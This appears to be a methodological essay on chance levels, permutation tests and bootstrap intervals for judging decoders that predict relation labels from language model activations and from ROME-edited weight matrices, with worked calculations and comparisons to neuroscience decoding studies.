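# Permutation and bootstrap tests for decoding relation labels from language model activations and weights

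## Facts, relation labels and the decoders that predict them

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A model with enough training completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", so something inside it must link the actress to the language. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work internally, look for this link in the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular sentence, and in the weights, which are learned in training and then stay the same for every sentence. They usually train a small classifier, called a probe or decoder, to predict a label from a vector inside the model. If the decoder predicts well on cases it wasn't trained on, the vector holds information about the label.

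A relation label names the kind of fact a sentence states, such as a person's mother tongue, a car's manufacturer or the continent an island belongs to. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, predicts it from the activations of small language models. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, predict it from weights they had edited to encode false facts. Both do much better than guessing. But Vicidomini had 60 pairs of sentences for each of eight relations, and Youssef and colleagues trained on 50 edits per relation. With so few examples, how to interpret these results depends heavily on what counts as chance accuracy, how well the words alone would predict the label, and how much the accuracy would change with different facts. To quantify these uncertainties, permutation tests rerun an analysis after shuffling the labels, and bootstrap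 methods recompute a result on facts redrawn at random from the same set.

### Facts and relation labels

In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) give the example of Miles Davis, who "plays the instrument" trumpet. The fact that Carol Jantsch plays the tuba has a different subject and object but the same relation. The relation label is the relation's name, so a decoder of relation labels should output "plays the instrument" for both facts, and it is not scored on whether it can distinguish a trumpet from a tuba.

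Both Vicidomini and Youssef and colleagues take their facts from CounterFact, a data set that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built to test methods for changing single facts in a model. Three of its entries look like this:

| Prompt | Relation label | True object | False object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | mother tongue | French | English |
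| Ferrari F40, developed by | manufacturer | Ferrari | Microsoft |
| Pidgeon Island belongs to the continent of | continent | Antarctica | Asia |

Meng and colleagues made each record from an entry in ParaRel, an older collection of facts with several hand-written templates for every relation. A template is a sentence with a gap for the subject, such as "The headquarters of {} is in". In one record, the subject is Gazi University and the true object is Ankara. They drew the false object, Glasgow, by weighted random sampling from the objects that ParaRel lists under the same relation. Two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", come from other templates for the relation. Ten more prompts concern other subjects with headquarters in Ankara, so that a researcher who edits the model to place the university in Glasgow can check that its answers for those subjects haven't changed.

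The way this data is built affects how the relation label can be decoded. Each template belongs to only one relation, so a decoder can predict the label from the template's wording alone. The false object is always of the right type (a wrong headquarters is still a place), so a true sentence and its false counterpart share a relation label. The average relation has 645 records but only 60 different objects, so each object appears about eleven times. Some objects also appear in more than one relation, such as English, which can be a mother tongue or an official language.

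### What a layer adds

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token, the hidden state. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models Vicidomini studied, this vector has 1,536 numbers and passes through 28 layers. Each layer changes the vector only by adding to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

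The running sum is called the residual stream. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the projection matrix, that returns it to its original width. Meng and colleagues ran models on sentences with a scrambled subject, restored individual internal states, and checked whether the model gave the right answer again. The feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject, mattered most. According to Hernandez and colleagues, these layers add information about Miles Davis to the vector for his name, including that he played the trumpet and where he was born.

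Each layer changes the residual stream only by adding vectors to it, so a researcher can record each vector and study it separately.

### Directions in activations

A direction is a vector in the space of activations or of weights, usually rescaled to length one so that only its orientation counts. Vicidomini obtains activation directions from minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one content word and in their truth: "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The model processes both, and the hidden states at the last token give a difference,

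d = h(true) − h(false).

The subtraction is meant to cancel the subject and template, which the two sentences share. It cannot do so completely, because the layers are nonlinear and process the changed word differently depending on its context. The difference d may therefore still contain information about the relation label from that context. It may also contain such information from the changed words themselves, since a difference between two languages need not look like a difference between two continents.

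The same subtraction works on what a single feed-forward layer adds. The write direction is what the layer adds for the true sentence minus what it adds for the false twin, f(true) − f(false). Vicidomini takes it one layer after the point where true and false sentences are easiest to tell apart, and decodes eight relation labels from it: mother tongue, languages spoken, manufacturer, citizenship, continent, official language, sport position and country of origin. Three of the eight have languages as their objects, which makes them harder to tell apart by object alone. The order of subtraction matters because if half the pairs of a relation ran false minus true, their directions would point the opposite way and largely cancel the others in an average.

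### Directions in weights

A weight direction is a change in a matrix. The method behind most of the edits considered here is ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing, by Meng and colleagues. It alters one projection matrix W so that the model will place, for example, the Space Needle in Paris. ROME starts by computing a key k, the widened feed-forward vector at the subject's last token, averaged over several random lead-in texts. It then searches for an output vector t that would make the model complete the prompt with the false object, with a penalty on changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

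W′ = W + u vᵀ, where v = C⁻¹k and u = (t − Wk) / (v · k).

Here C summarises how keys vary across ordinary text (Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia), and it keeps the edit from disturbing other keys much. The edited matrix W′ maps the key for the Space Needle, k, to the vector for Paris, t, because W′k = Wk + u(v · k) = Wk + (t − Wk) = t.

The product u vᵀ is a matrix of rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. With u = (2, −1) and v = (1, 3), the rows are (2, 6) and (−1, −3). So an update to a matrix with millions of entries comes down to two vectors, and they carry different things. The vector v depends on the subject alone. A decoder that works from v can find the relation only by way of the subject, because cars have manufacturers and islands have continents. The relation's own wording enters through u, since the search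 for t used the prompt. (Youssef and colleagues write the matrix the other way round, so their u and v trade places.)

Fine-tuning, ordinary further training on the new fact, also yields a weight direction, which is the matrix after training minus the matrix before. Meng and colleagues use for comparison a version that changes only one projection matrix. This difference generally has a rank well above one, and a decoder has to take it as one long list of numbers.

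Youssef and colleagues assume a defender who has the tampered model but not the original, so they give their decoder the whole edited matrix W′. This is harder than reading u and v, but not by as much as it seems, because all edits of one model start from the same W. Subtracting the average of the edited matrices removes W and leaves only the variation between updates.

### Two decoders

Vicidomini uses a nearest-centroid decoder. It averages the training directions for each relation to get that relation's centroid, then gives a new direction the label of the closest centroid.

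Suppose that directions had only two coordinates, and that each of three relations came with two training facts:

| Relation label | Training directions | Centroid | Squared distance from (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother tongue | (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 |
| manufacturer | (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.3, 0.9) | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 |
| continent | (0, −1) and (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.3, −0.9) | 0.81 + 2.89 = 3.70 |

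Suppose a new fact has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The mother-tongue centroid is closest, so the decoder predicts "mother tongue". If the second mother-tongue training fact had the direction (0.8, −0.6) instead of (0.8, 0.6), the centroid would move to (0.9, −0.3), its squared distance from the new fact would rise to 0.09 + 1.21 = 1.30, and the decoder would predict "manufacturer", even though the new fact is the same. Two training facts per relation is an extreme case, but predictions still vary with the choice of training facts when there are fifty, though less.

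Youssef and colleagues use logistic regression after principal component analysis. The projection matrix they edit in GPT-2 XL has about ten million entries, and they have 50 training edits per relation. With so many more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can almost always sort its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. Principal component analysis shortens the vectors: it finds the directions along which the matrices differ most from one another, and Youssef and colleagues keep the coordinates along 50 of them. Logistic regression then learns a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each relation k, and turns the shortened vector z into probabilities:

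P(k | z) = exp(wₖ · z + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z + bⱼ).

The predicted label is the relation with the highest probability. Unlike the nearest-centroid rule, which treats all coordinates alike, logistic regression can learn near-zero weights for coordinates that vary a lot but are unrelated to the relation. However, it has more parameters to fit from the same few facts.

### Training facts, test facts and some statistical terms

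Because a decoder can memorise its training facts, its score on them is weak evidence that it can label new ones. Researchers therefore set some facts aside for testing and report the held-out accuracy, the share of these that the decoder labels correctly. Youssef and colleagues test on 50 further edits per relation. When facts are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher divides the facts into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. With 480 facts, each round trains on 384 and tests on 96.

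The separation between training and test facts has to cover every choice that uses the labels, not only the fitting of the decoder. Vicidomini compares 29 levels of the network to find the one that best separates true from false, and picks it using the training facts alone, because the best of 29 scores would look good by luck. The two sentences of a minimal pair also stay on the same side of the split, so that the decoder is not trained on the twin of a test sentence.

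A null hypothesis is the explanation that a test is meant to rule out, for instance that the direction has no connection with the relation label. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as good as the one observed. Suppose a decoder chooses between two equally common relations and labels 8 of 10 test facts correctly. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 8 right with probability 56/1024, so the p-value is about 0.055. The p-value is not the probability that the decoder is guessing, which also depends on how plausible guessing was beforehand.

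A confidence interval gives a range for the accuracy the decoder would reach over all facts of the kind sampled. If the study were repeated many times, at least 95 per cent of the 95 per cent intervals would contain the true accuracy, provided the method's assumptions hold. For a decoder that is right on 8 out of 10 facts, the standard exact interval runs from 44 to 97 per cent, so ten facts give only a rough estimate of its accuracy.

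### Three questions about an accuracy

To test whether the direction carries the relation label, we compare the decoder's accuracy with chance accuracy, the score expected when the vectors contain no information about the label. A decoder can score above chance by luck, so we also shuffle the labels, keeping the same facts and decoder, to see what scores luck can produce.

Beating shuffled labels does not show that the direction carries more information than the words. Each CounterFact template belongs to one relation, and continents are a short list, so a decoder that picked up traces of the template, or detected that "Asia" was one of the two objects, would beat shuffled labels easily. The direction therefore has to be compared with a lexical baseline, a decoder that sees only the words or something close to them. The decoding advantage is the held-out accuracy from the direction minus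 the baseline's accuracy on the same facts.

The sixty pairs per relation are a sample, and a different sixty would give a different accuracy and advantage. Bootstrap intervals estimate how much these values would vary between samples, assuming that the facts are independent draws. Facts that share an object or a template are not independent. Resampling facts from one template per relation also cannot show how the results would change with a different template.

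## Published accuracies for relation labels read from activations and edited weights

Vicidomini's decoder chose among eight relations and labelled 74 per cent of facts correctly in one model and 82 per cent in another. Youssef and colleagues report accuracies from 27 to 99 per cent, depending on the model and the number of relations. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, including the decoders' baseline scores.

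### Eight relations from what one layer adds

Vicidomini decodes relation labels as part of a study of how language models represent truth. For each model, the study finds a direction in activation space, the truth axis, that separates true from false sentences, and the layer where it separates them best, the peak. One layer after the peak, the feed-forward part adds a vector that points towards the false side of the axis. The relation decoder tests whether this happens in the same way for every kind of fact. If it did, the directions of the added vectors (the write directions) would be interchangeable for mother tongues and continents, and a decoder couldn't tell the two relations apart.

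Vicidomini ran the test on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and excluded the smaller Llama-3.2-1B under a rule fixed in advance. Llama-3.2-1B had the weakest truth axis of the four models in the study, and sixty pairs per relation might have yielded only noise. The write directions come from layer 17 in Qwen, with 2,048 coordinates, and layer 10 in Llama, with 3,072.

Besides the three relations with languages as their objects, the eight include two with countries (citizenship and country of origin). The first version of the paper gives these results:

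| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the write direction | 74.17% | 81.67% |
| Lexical baseline | 39.17% | 42.08% |
| 95th percentile with shuffled labels | about 15.5% | about 15.5% |
| Chance accuracy | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Advantage over the lexical baseline | 35.0 points | 39.6 points |

Only about one shuffled run in twenty scored above 15.5 per cent. The p-value is 0.0099 for both models, the lowest that 100 shuffles can give. The lexical baseline scores three times chance, even though it uses only a crude representation of the words. It differs between the two models, which suggests that Vicidomini computed it from each model's own early representation of the words rather than from the text alone.

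When Vicidomini had the two models complete 200 CounterFact prompts, Qwen gave the true object for 38 per cent and Llama for 42 per cent. These figures are lower bounds on the share of facts each model has learned, since a model can phrase a correct answer differently. The decoder must therefore be labelling many facts that the model can't complete. This is possible because a model can represent a sentence as being about someone's mother tongue without being able to name the language.

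### How many facts the percentages stand for

Vicidomini does not plainly state the number of test facts, but the percentages narrow it down. Eight relations with sixty pairs each make 480 pairs. If a quarter of them had served as the test set, there would be 120 test facts, and the lexical baseline of 42.08 per cent would mean 50.5 correct answers. A fifth, or 96 facts, doesn't work either, because 40 correct answers make 41.67 per cent and 41 make 42.71. Both 240 and 480 fit all four percentages:

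| | Reported accuracy | Correct out of 240 | Correct out of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, write direction | 74.17% | 178 | 356 |
| Llama, write direction | 81.67% | 196 | 392 |
| Qwen, lexical baseline | 39.17% | 94 | 188 |
| Llama, lexical baseline | 42.08% | 101 | 202 |

The most likely designs are therefore a test set of half the pairs, or cross-validation in which each pair is tested once. The percentages could also be averages over several smaller test sets, since two splits with 120 test facts each would produce the same values.

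A decoder that guesses among eight relations exceeds about 16 per cent accuracy one time in twenty on 240 facts, and about 15 per cent on 480. The reported threshold lies between these values, so the shuffled runs don't show whether the test used 240 or 480 facts.

If the facts were independent, the standard error of Qwen's 74.17 per cent accuracy would be 2.8 points with 240 facts and 2.0 with 480, a moderate difference. The study's limitations listed by Vicidomini include the lack of bootstrap error bars and the use of a single sentence form for each relation.

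### Sentences without a full stop

Whether the sentences end with a full stop may matter more than the number of facts. According to the later version of the paper, Vicidomini's earlier analyses of eight relations used sentences without one. The last token of such a sentence is the object, or the last piece of it. For Danielle Darrieux, the write direction would be what the layer adds at "French" minus what it adds at "English".

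The later version ends every sentence with a full stop and takes the activations there. Both sentences of a pair now end in the same token, so any difference between their activations must have reached the full stop from earlier tokens through attention. Vicidomini measured the effect on truth detection. Before the first layer, the chance that a true sentence scores above a false one should be exactly 0.5. It was 0.5 with the full stop, but averaged 0.534 over six models without it. The truth axes from sentences with and without the full stop also point in rather different directions, with a cosine of 0.474 (identical directions would give 1).

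The effect is probably larger for relation labels. The object is strong evidence of the relation, since a sentence that ends in "Asia" is probably about continents, but it is weak evidence of whether the sentence is true, because true and false objects come from the same relation. A decoder that reads the layer's addition at the word "Asia" therefore has a much easier task than one that reads it at a full stop, and the 74 and 82 per cent appear to come from the easier task.

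The later version extends the study to fourteen models and 33 relations, and still stores the average write direction for each relation. Its main results on relations concern how similarly different models arrange their truth axes, and do not include decoding accuracy.

### Relation labels from edited matrices

Youssef and colleagues wanted to help a defender work out what a malicious edit had changed. Their main method recovers the new object from the edited weights, and knowing the relation would give the defender another part of the fact. They used the 31 CounterFact relations with at least 200 facts, edited one fact at a time with ROME, and kept 100 successful edits per relation, each of which produced one edited matrix.

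For each experiment they drew a number of relations at random. They fitted the principal component analysis on at most 100 matrices, spread equally over the relations, before training the classifier on 50 edits per relation and testing it on 50 more. They did this with five random draws of relations and averaged the accuracies, shown here in per cent:

| Relations | Test edits per draw | Random baseline | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
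|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50.60 | 99.40 | 96.00 | 92.40 |
| 5 | 250 | 19.60 | 90.32 | 92.24 | 78.56 |
| 10 | 500 | 10.32 | 84.64 | 83.20 | 56.72 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 3.59 | 64.88 | 57.20 | 26.59 |

The accuracies fall steeply down the table, but so does the random baseline. Llama's 26.59 per cent with thirty relations is more than seven times the baseline, while its 92.40 per cent with two relations is less than twice the baseline. The design may also explain part of the fall, because the principal component analysis is fitted on up to 50 matrices per relation when there are two relations and about three when there are thirty. With so few matrices, the 50 coordinates may miss differences between relations that a projection fitted on more would have kept.

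Which relations are drawn also affects the five-run averages more at the top of the table, with two relations per draw, than at the bottom, with thirty. The 31 relations form 465 possible pairs, some surely easier to tell apart than others, and the average covers only five. Any two draws of thirty share at least 29 relations, so those five runs nearly repeat one experiment. Youssef and colleagues mention standard deviations in the text, but their table gives only averages.

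Why Llama does worse is unclear. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix points in almost the same direction as ROME's update (a cosine of 0.98), while in Llama 3 the cosine is 0.20. Even if the original weights obscure the edit more in Llama 3, that can't fully explain the lower accuracy, because principal component analysis removes those weights when it subtracts the average matrix. Youssef and colleagues leave the cause open, and suggest that more coordinates or a stronger classifier might raise the accuracy.

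Youssef and colleagues compare their relation decoder only with the random baseline. They call its accuracies "significantly higher" but describe no significance test. The gaps are so large that chance is not a serious worry. It is harder to tell what the decoder picks up, because ROME's update depends on the subject and the new object as well as on the relation. The same paper shows that the new object can be recovered from the edited matrix. They retrained one layer of each model to output the object from that matrix, and it was correct for 99.4 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL, 97.6 per cent in GPT-J and 96.5 per cent in Llama 3. This method is much more complex than logistic regression on 50 coordinates, so the result doesn't prove that the relation decoder uses the object. Still, a decoder that predicts the relation from the object alone would be an obvious comparison, and they don't report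 one.

Eight relations would fall between the rows for five and ten, where GPT-2 XL scores 90 and 85 per cent and Llama 3 scores 79 and 57. Vicidomini's 74 and 82 per cent are similar. This is not evidence that activations and weights carry the relation equally well, since the models, relations and decoders all differ. An edit is also an unusually strong signal. Youssef and colleagues attribute the easy recovery of objects mainly to the edited model overfitting to them.

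### Relations between words

More data would not remove the problem with words. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) uses over 6.8 million triplets, each with a target word, a relation and a related word. The six relations are between word meanings. Hypernymy links a word to a more general term, such as "dog" to "animal", and hyponymy is the reverse. Holonymy and meronymy link wholes and parts, and the other two relations are synonymy and antonymy.

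Their decoder is a bilinear probe. It gives every relation r a matrix W_r, and scores how well the relation fits a pair of words with vectors e_w and e_v:

score = e_wᵀ W_r e_v.

If e_w = (1, 0), e_v = (0, 1), and the rows of W_r are (0, 1) and (0, 0), the score is 1, and swapping the two words makes it 0. The probe can therefore represent a relation that holds in only one direction, such as hypernymy. A symmetric W_r would give the same score in either order, which suits synonymy. Many earlier probes joined the two vectors end to end. Cao and colleagues object that this creates a new space of word pairs, whereas the question was about the space the model uses.

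The study compared causal models, which predict the next token from the preceding ones, with masked models, which fill in gaps, and diffusion models, which generate text by gradually restoring it from noise. Words in asymmetric relations occupied fairly distinct regions. In the causal type, the words themselves tended to matter more than their context, while context tended to matter more in the other two types. Qwen and Llama are also causal models, though the manufacturer relation is very different from the hypernym relation.

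A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on whether the test words appeared in its training data. Cao and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which another group trained a probe to detect hypernymy in BERT, a masked language model, and tested it on 576 word pairs. Its accuracy was above 90 per cent when the target word had appeared in training and only the hypernym was new, but fell below 60 per cent, close to chance, when both words were new.

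### Attributes from adapters

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) decodes labels from LoRA adapters, another kind of weight change. A LoRA adapter adapts a model to a task by adding a low-rank matrix BA to a weight matrix. Different factors can give the same product (doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged), so a decoder that reads B and A directly may learn arbitrary details of the factorisation. ROME's u and v have the same ambiguity, which Youssef and colleagues avoid by using the whole matrix. *W2T* removes it with a singular value decomposition of BA. A transformer turns the resulting components into one vector per adapter, and a linear classifier predicts the labels from that vector.

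The labels describe the data each adapter was trained on, such as emotions in text, features of faces or traits of birds. Han and colleagues split the adapters 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets, and averaged results over five runs. They compared W2T with four other networks, two of which appear below: a plain multilayer perceptron, which takes the raw factors as input, and GLNet, whose architecture handles the ambiguity. Each cell gives micro-F1 and then AUROC, in per cent.

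| Network | Emotions | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 21.67 / 49.40 | 40.64 / 51.60 | 26.23 / 47.81 |
| GLNet | 9.97 / 47.77 | 74.83 / 89.53 | 38.69 / 69.84 |
| W2T | 24.84 / 61.25 | 75.02 / 89.64 | 43.24 / 73.72 |

AUROC is the percent chance that an adapter with an attribute scores above one without it, so guessing gives 50. Micro-F1 combines the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of actual attributes that the classifier finds, and it has no fixed chance level. On faces, the perceptron has a micro-F1 of 40.64 although its AUROC is barely above 50. A classifier can reach a micro-F1 that high by predicting common attributes for every adapter.

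On emotions, all three networks that read raw factors have an AUROC between 49 and 52, close to the 50 expected by chance. This casts doubt on Han and colleagues' conclusion that these networks already recover some information about emotions. Scores with shuffled labels would have shown how much F1 a network can get without such information. W2T's score of 61.25 on emotions is clearly better than those of the other methods, but on faces it leads GLNet by only 0.1 points.

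The comparisons in the four studies leave different gaps:

| Study | Compared with | Missing from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vicidomini | Chance, shuffled labels and a lexical baseline | Error bars; a second template for each relation |
| Youssef and colleagues | Random guessing | Shuffled labels; a baseline from the subject, object or template; the spread over the five draws |
| Cao and colleagues | Three types of language model; words against context | Relations between named things, such as manufacturer |
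| Han and colleagues | Four other networks that read the same adapters | Shuffled labels; a classifier that always predicts the common attributes |

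## Chance accuracy with several relations and few facts

With eight equally common relations, guessing averages 12.5 per cent accuracy over many tests. In a single test on 240 facts, it scores above 12.5 per cent about 45 per cent of the time. An accuracy slightly above 1/K is therefore no evidence that the decoder has found the label in the directions. To interpret an accuracy, we need to know how far above 1/K guessing is likely to score.

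### The binomial threshold

Take a decoder that has finished training and test it on n facts, drawn independently from K equally common relations. If the directions carry no information about the label, each prediction is right with probability 1/K, whatever happens on the other facts. The number of correct predictions X then has a binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, i) (1/K)ⁱ (1 − 1/K)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = x to n,

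where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i facts out of n. A single prediction counts as 1 with probability 1/K and as 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1/K and its variance is 1/K − 1/K². The variances of independent predictions add up, so X has mean n/K and variance n(1/K)(1 − 1/K). Dividing X by n turns it into an accuracy, with standard deviation

SD = √[(1/K)(1 − 1/K) / n].

With eight relations and 240 facts, the standard deviation of chance accuracy is √(0.125 × 0.875 / 240) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. Halving it requires four times as many facts.

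The critical accuracy at the 5 per cent level is the lowest score that guessing reaches or exceeds in at most 5 per cent of tests. For eight relations:

| Test facts | Expected correct | SD of accuracy | Correct answers needed | Critical accuracy | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 6.8 points | 7 | 29.2% | 23.6% |
| 80 | 10 | 3.7 points | 16 | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| 240 | 30 | 2.1 points | 40 | 16.7% | 16.0% |
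| 480 | 60 | 1.5 points | 73 | 15.2% | 15.0% |

The last column is 1/K + 1.645 SD, a common shortcut that works well with hundreds of facts. With 24 facts it is more than five points too low, partly because each fact changes accuracy by 4.2 points and partly because the binomial distribution is skewed when 1/K is small.

Vicidomini's shuffled-label threshold of about 15.5 per cent is compatible with either 240 or 480 facts, because it comes from only 100 shuffles and so has a standard error of roughly 0.5 points with 240 facts and 0.3 with 480. The number of facts hardly matters for Vicidomini's main result. If the test set had 240, the decoder for Qwen labelled 178 correctly, and 40 would have been enough.

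Much of the literature on such thresholds comes from neuroscience, where researchers train the same kinds of classifier on brain recordings. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, published a table of thresholds for two, four and eight classes. It lists the 95th percentile of the binomial distribution, which a decoder has to exceed, not just match. For eight classes and 20 test items, the table gives 25 per cent, or five correct answers. Guessing gets five or more right in 9.5 per cent of tests, so a decoder needs at least six.

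*See, Hear, or Feel*, a study of a brain–computer interface with four choices, makes this mistake. It treats 8 correct trials out of 18 as significant at the 5 per cent level, but guessing does at least that well 5.7 per cent of the time. For tests of six trials, it sets the threshold at 50 per cent accuracy, but guessing gets three or more right 17 per cent of the time.

### When the baseline is itself a sample

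Youssef and colleagues report a simulated random baseline beside each accuracy. For three relations it is 30.53 per cent, when guessing should average 33.33. Five draws of 150 test edits gave 750 guesses, so about 229 were right instead of the expected 250. The standard deviation is √(750 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 12.9 guesses, which puts the baseline 1.6 standard deviations below 1/K. A gap at least that large, in either direction, occurs by chance about one time in ten, so one among the full table's eight baselines is unsurprising. The other seven all lie within 1.3 standard deviations of 1/K.

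Nothing is wrong with the baseline, but 1/K would have been a better comparison because it is exact and needs no extra computation. A decoder with 33 per cent accuracy would look almost three points better than guessing if compared with 30.53 per cent.

The calculation can count all 750 guesses because each is an independent random choice, even if the same edit comes up in two draws. With thirty relations, Youssef and colleagues made 7,500 test predictions with the decoder but had only 3,100 edited matrices in total, so many matrices must have been tested more than once. A binomial test with n = 7,500 would overstate the evidence because it would treat repeated predictions on the same matrix as independent.

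### Relations of unequal size

Both studies used equal numbers of facts per relation, but a researcher who keeps only the facts a model can complete will have more facts for some relations than for others. For example, Vicidomini mentions three relations for which the share of completed facts ranged from 12 to 42 per cent.

Suppose a test set has 100 mother-tongue facts and 20 from each of seven other relations. A decoder that ignores the direction can score in several ways (the F1 values are approximate):

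| Rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "mother tongue" | 41.7% | 12.5% | 7.4% |
| Guess in proportion to the relations' sizes | 22.2% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Guess all eight equally often | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.2% |

Plain accuracy should be compared with the first rule's 41.7 per cent, the share of the largest relation. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity* describes a test against this level, z = (H − C) / √[C(N − C)/N], where H is the number of correct predictions, C the size of the largest class and N the number of test items. Here the denominator is 7.6, so a decoder needs about 113 correct answers, or 47 per cent, to pass the test.

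Balanced accuracy is the average recall over relations, where a relation's recall is the share of its facts that the decoder labels correctly. With K relations, the chance level of balanced accuracy is always 1/K. A rule that ignores the direction assigns label k to the same share qₖ of facts in every relation, so its recall for relation k is qₖ. These shares add up to 1, so their average over the K relations is 1/K.

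Balanced accuracy varies more by chance than a binomial distribution would, because the small relations count as much as the large one. With equal guessing, its standard deviation in this example is 2.5 points, against 2.1 for plain accuracy. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* compares balanced accuracy with a binomial threshold for the whole test set, which is somewhat too lenient when classes differ in size.

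F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a label's predictions that are correct: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the average over relations, with each weighted equally. It has no single chance level, as the table shows, but with a large test set, no rule that ignores the direction can score above 1/K. For such a rule, precision is the relation's share of the facts and recall is qₖ. F1 is at most the average of the two, and these averages sum to 1 over the K relations. With few facts, shuffling the labels gives a better estimate of the scores that chance can produce.

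A decoder can have high plain accuracy without having learned anything. In a breast-cancer data set, *Diagnostic biases in translational bioinformatics* reports an accuracy of 72.7 per cent for one classifier and 73.8 per cent for another. The first put every patient in the same class, so its balanced accuracy was 50 per cent. The second had a balanced accuracy of 59 per cent. *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons* (2026) gives a more informative report. Its decoder predicts which of two axes a visual neuron's preferred orientation is closer to, and it was right for 79 per cent of neurons in living tissue. The paper also reports that always giving the more common answer would have scored 56 per cent, and that the decoder's accuracy averaged 74 per cent over eight ranges of orientation, for which a constant answer would get about 50 per cent.

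### Comparing different numbers of relations

Going from two relations to thirty lowers the accuracies for edited weights but raises their ratio to chance, so neither figure allows a fair comparison. A common remedy rescales accuracy a by its chance level c:

s = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect decoder scores 1. The formula comes from a simple model in which the decoder knows the label for a share s of the facts and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = s + (1 − s)c, and solving for s gives the formula. With c = 1/K, the accuracies reported by Youssef and colleagues become:

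| Relations | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.8% | 92.0% | 84.8% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 77.6% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| 20 | 71.5% | 66.4% | 29.9% |
| 30 | 63.7% | 55.7% | 24.1% |

Vicidomini's decoder scores 70.5 per cent for Qwen and 79.0 for Llama on the same scale. A lower chance level does not explain the decline down the table, but the decline doesn't imply that the decoder extracts less information about each relation when there are thirty relations.

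The model behind the formula is too simple because it assumes that a decoder either identifies the label or guesses at random. Decoders usually rule out some relations but not others, so each added relation is another alternative that the correct one must outrank. Llama's decoder ranks the correct relation above a single alternative 92.4 per cent of the time. If its comparisons with 29 alternatives were independent, the correct relation would rank first with probability 0.924²⁹, or 10 per cent. The actual accuracy is 27 per cent. The comparisons are surely not independent, since a clear direction helps separate the correct relation from every alternative at once, but the calculation shows that a steep fall in accuracy is normal as relations are added. Rescaled accuracy corrects for the advantage of guessing among fewer options, but not for the difficulty of distinguishing the correct relation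 from more alternatives.

### Why cross-validated accuracies are not binomial

The binomial threshold assumes one fixed decoder and independent test facts. Cross-validation breaks both assumptions, because it trains several decoders and uses every fact for training as well as testing. One unusual fact can therefore be mislabelled when it is tested and shift the predictions for many others when it is used for training.

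Combrisson and Jerbi generated 100 sets of random noise, divided each into two or four arbitrary classes, and ran three kinds of classifier with ten-fold cross-validation on 24 to 500 samples. With fewer than 100 samples, accuracy sometimes reached 70 per cent with two classes and 50 per cent with four. Using five folds changed the results little. Repeating the procedure twenty times with new folds also had little effect, as expected, because the samples stay the same. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a single sample in each round, gave more variable results. Brain recordings made before a stimulus and labelled with the upcoming event gave results similar to those from the noise.

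They conclude that a chance level of 1/K holds only for infinite samples. This wording is confusing because, with a fixed decoder and balanced classes, the average accuracy of guessing is 1/K for any number of facts, and only the spread depends on sample size. They are still right to advise testing for significance.

Combrisson and Jerbi also computed thresholds for one of their classifiers from 10,000 shuffles of the labels. These were close to the binomial thresholds, and slightly stricter for small samples. In *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, Noirhomme, Lesenfants and Gomez (2014) also classified random data, but found that cross-validated accuracies did not follow the binomial distribution. The permutation test, which repeats the whole cross-validation for each shuffle, was unaffected. The two papers differ mostly in emphasis, since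 Combrisson and Jerbi cite this work and accept that departures from the binomial can be serious below about 100 samples. If cross-validation slightly widened the spread of accuracies, that could also explain why Vicidomini's threshold with 480 facts is 15.5 per cent, when the binomial gives 15.0.

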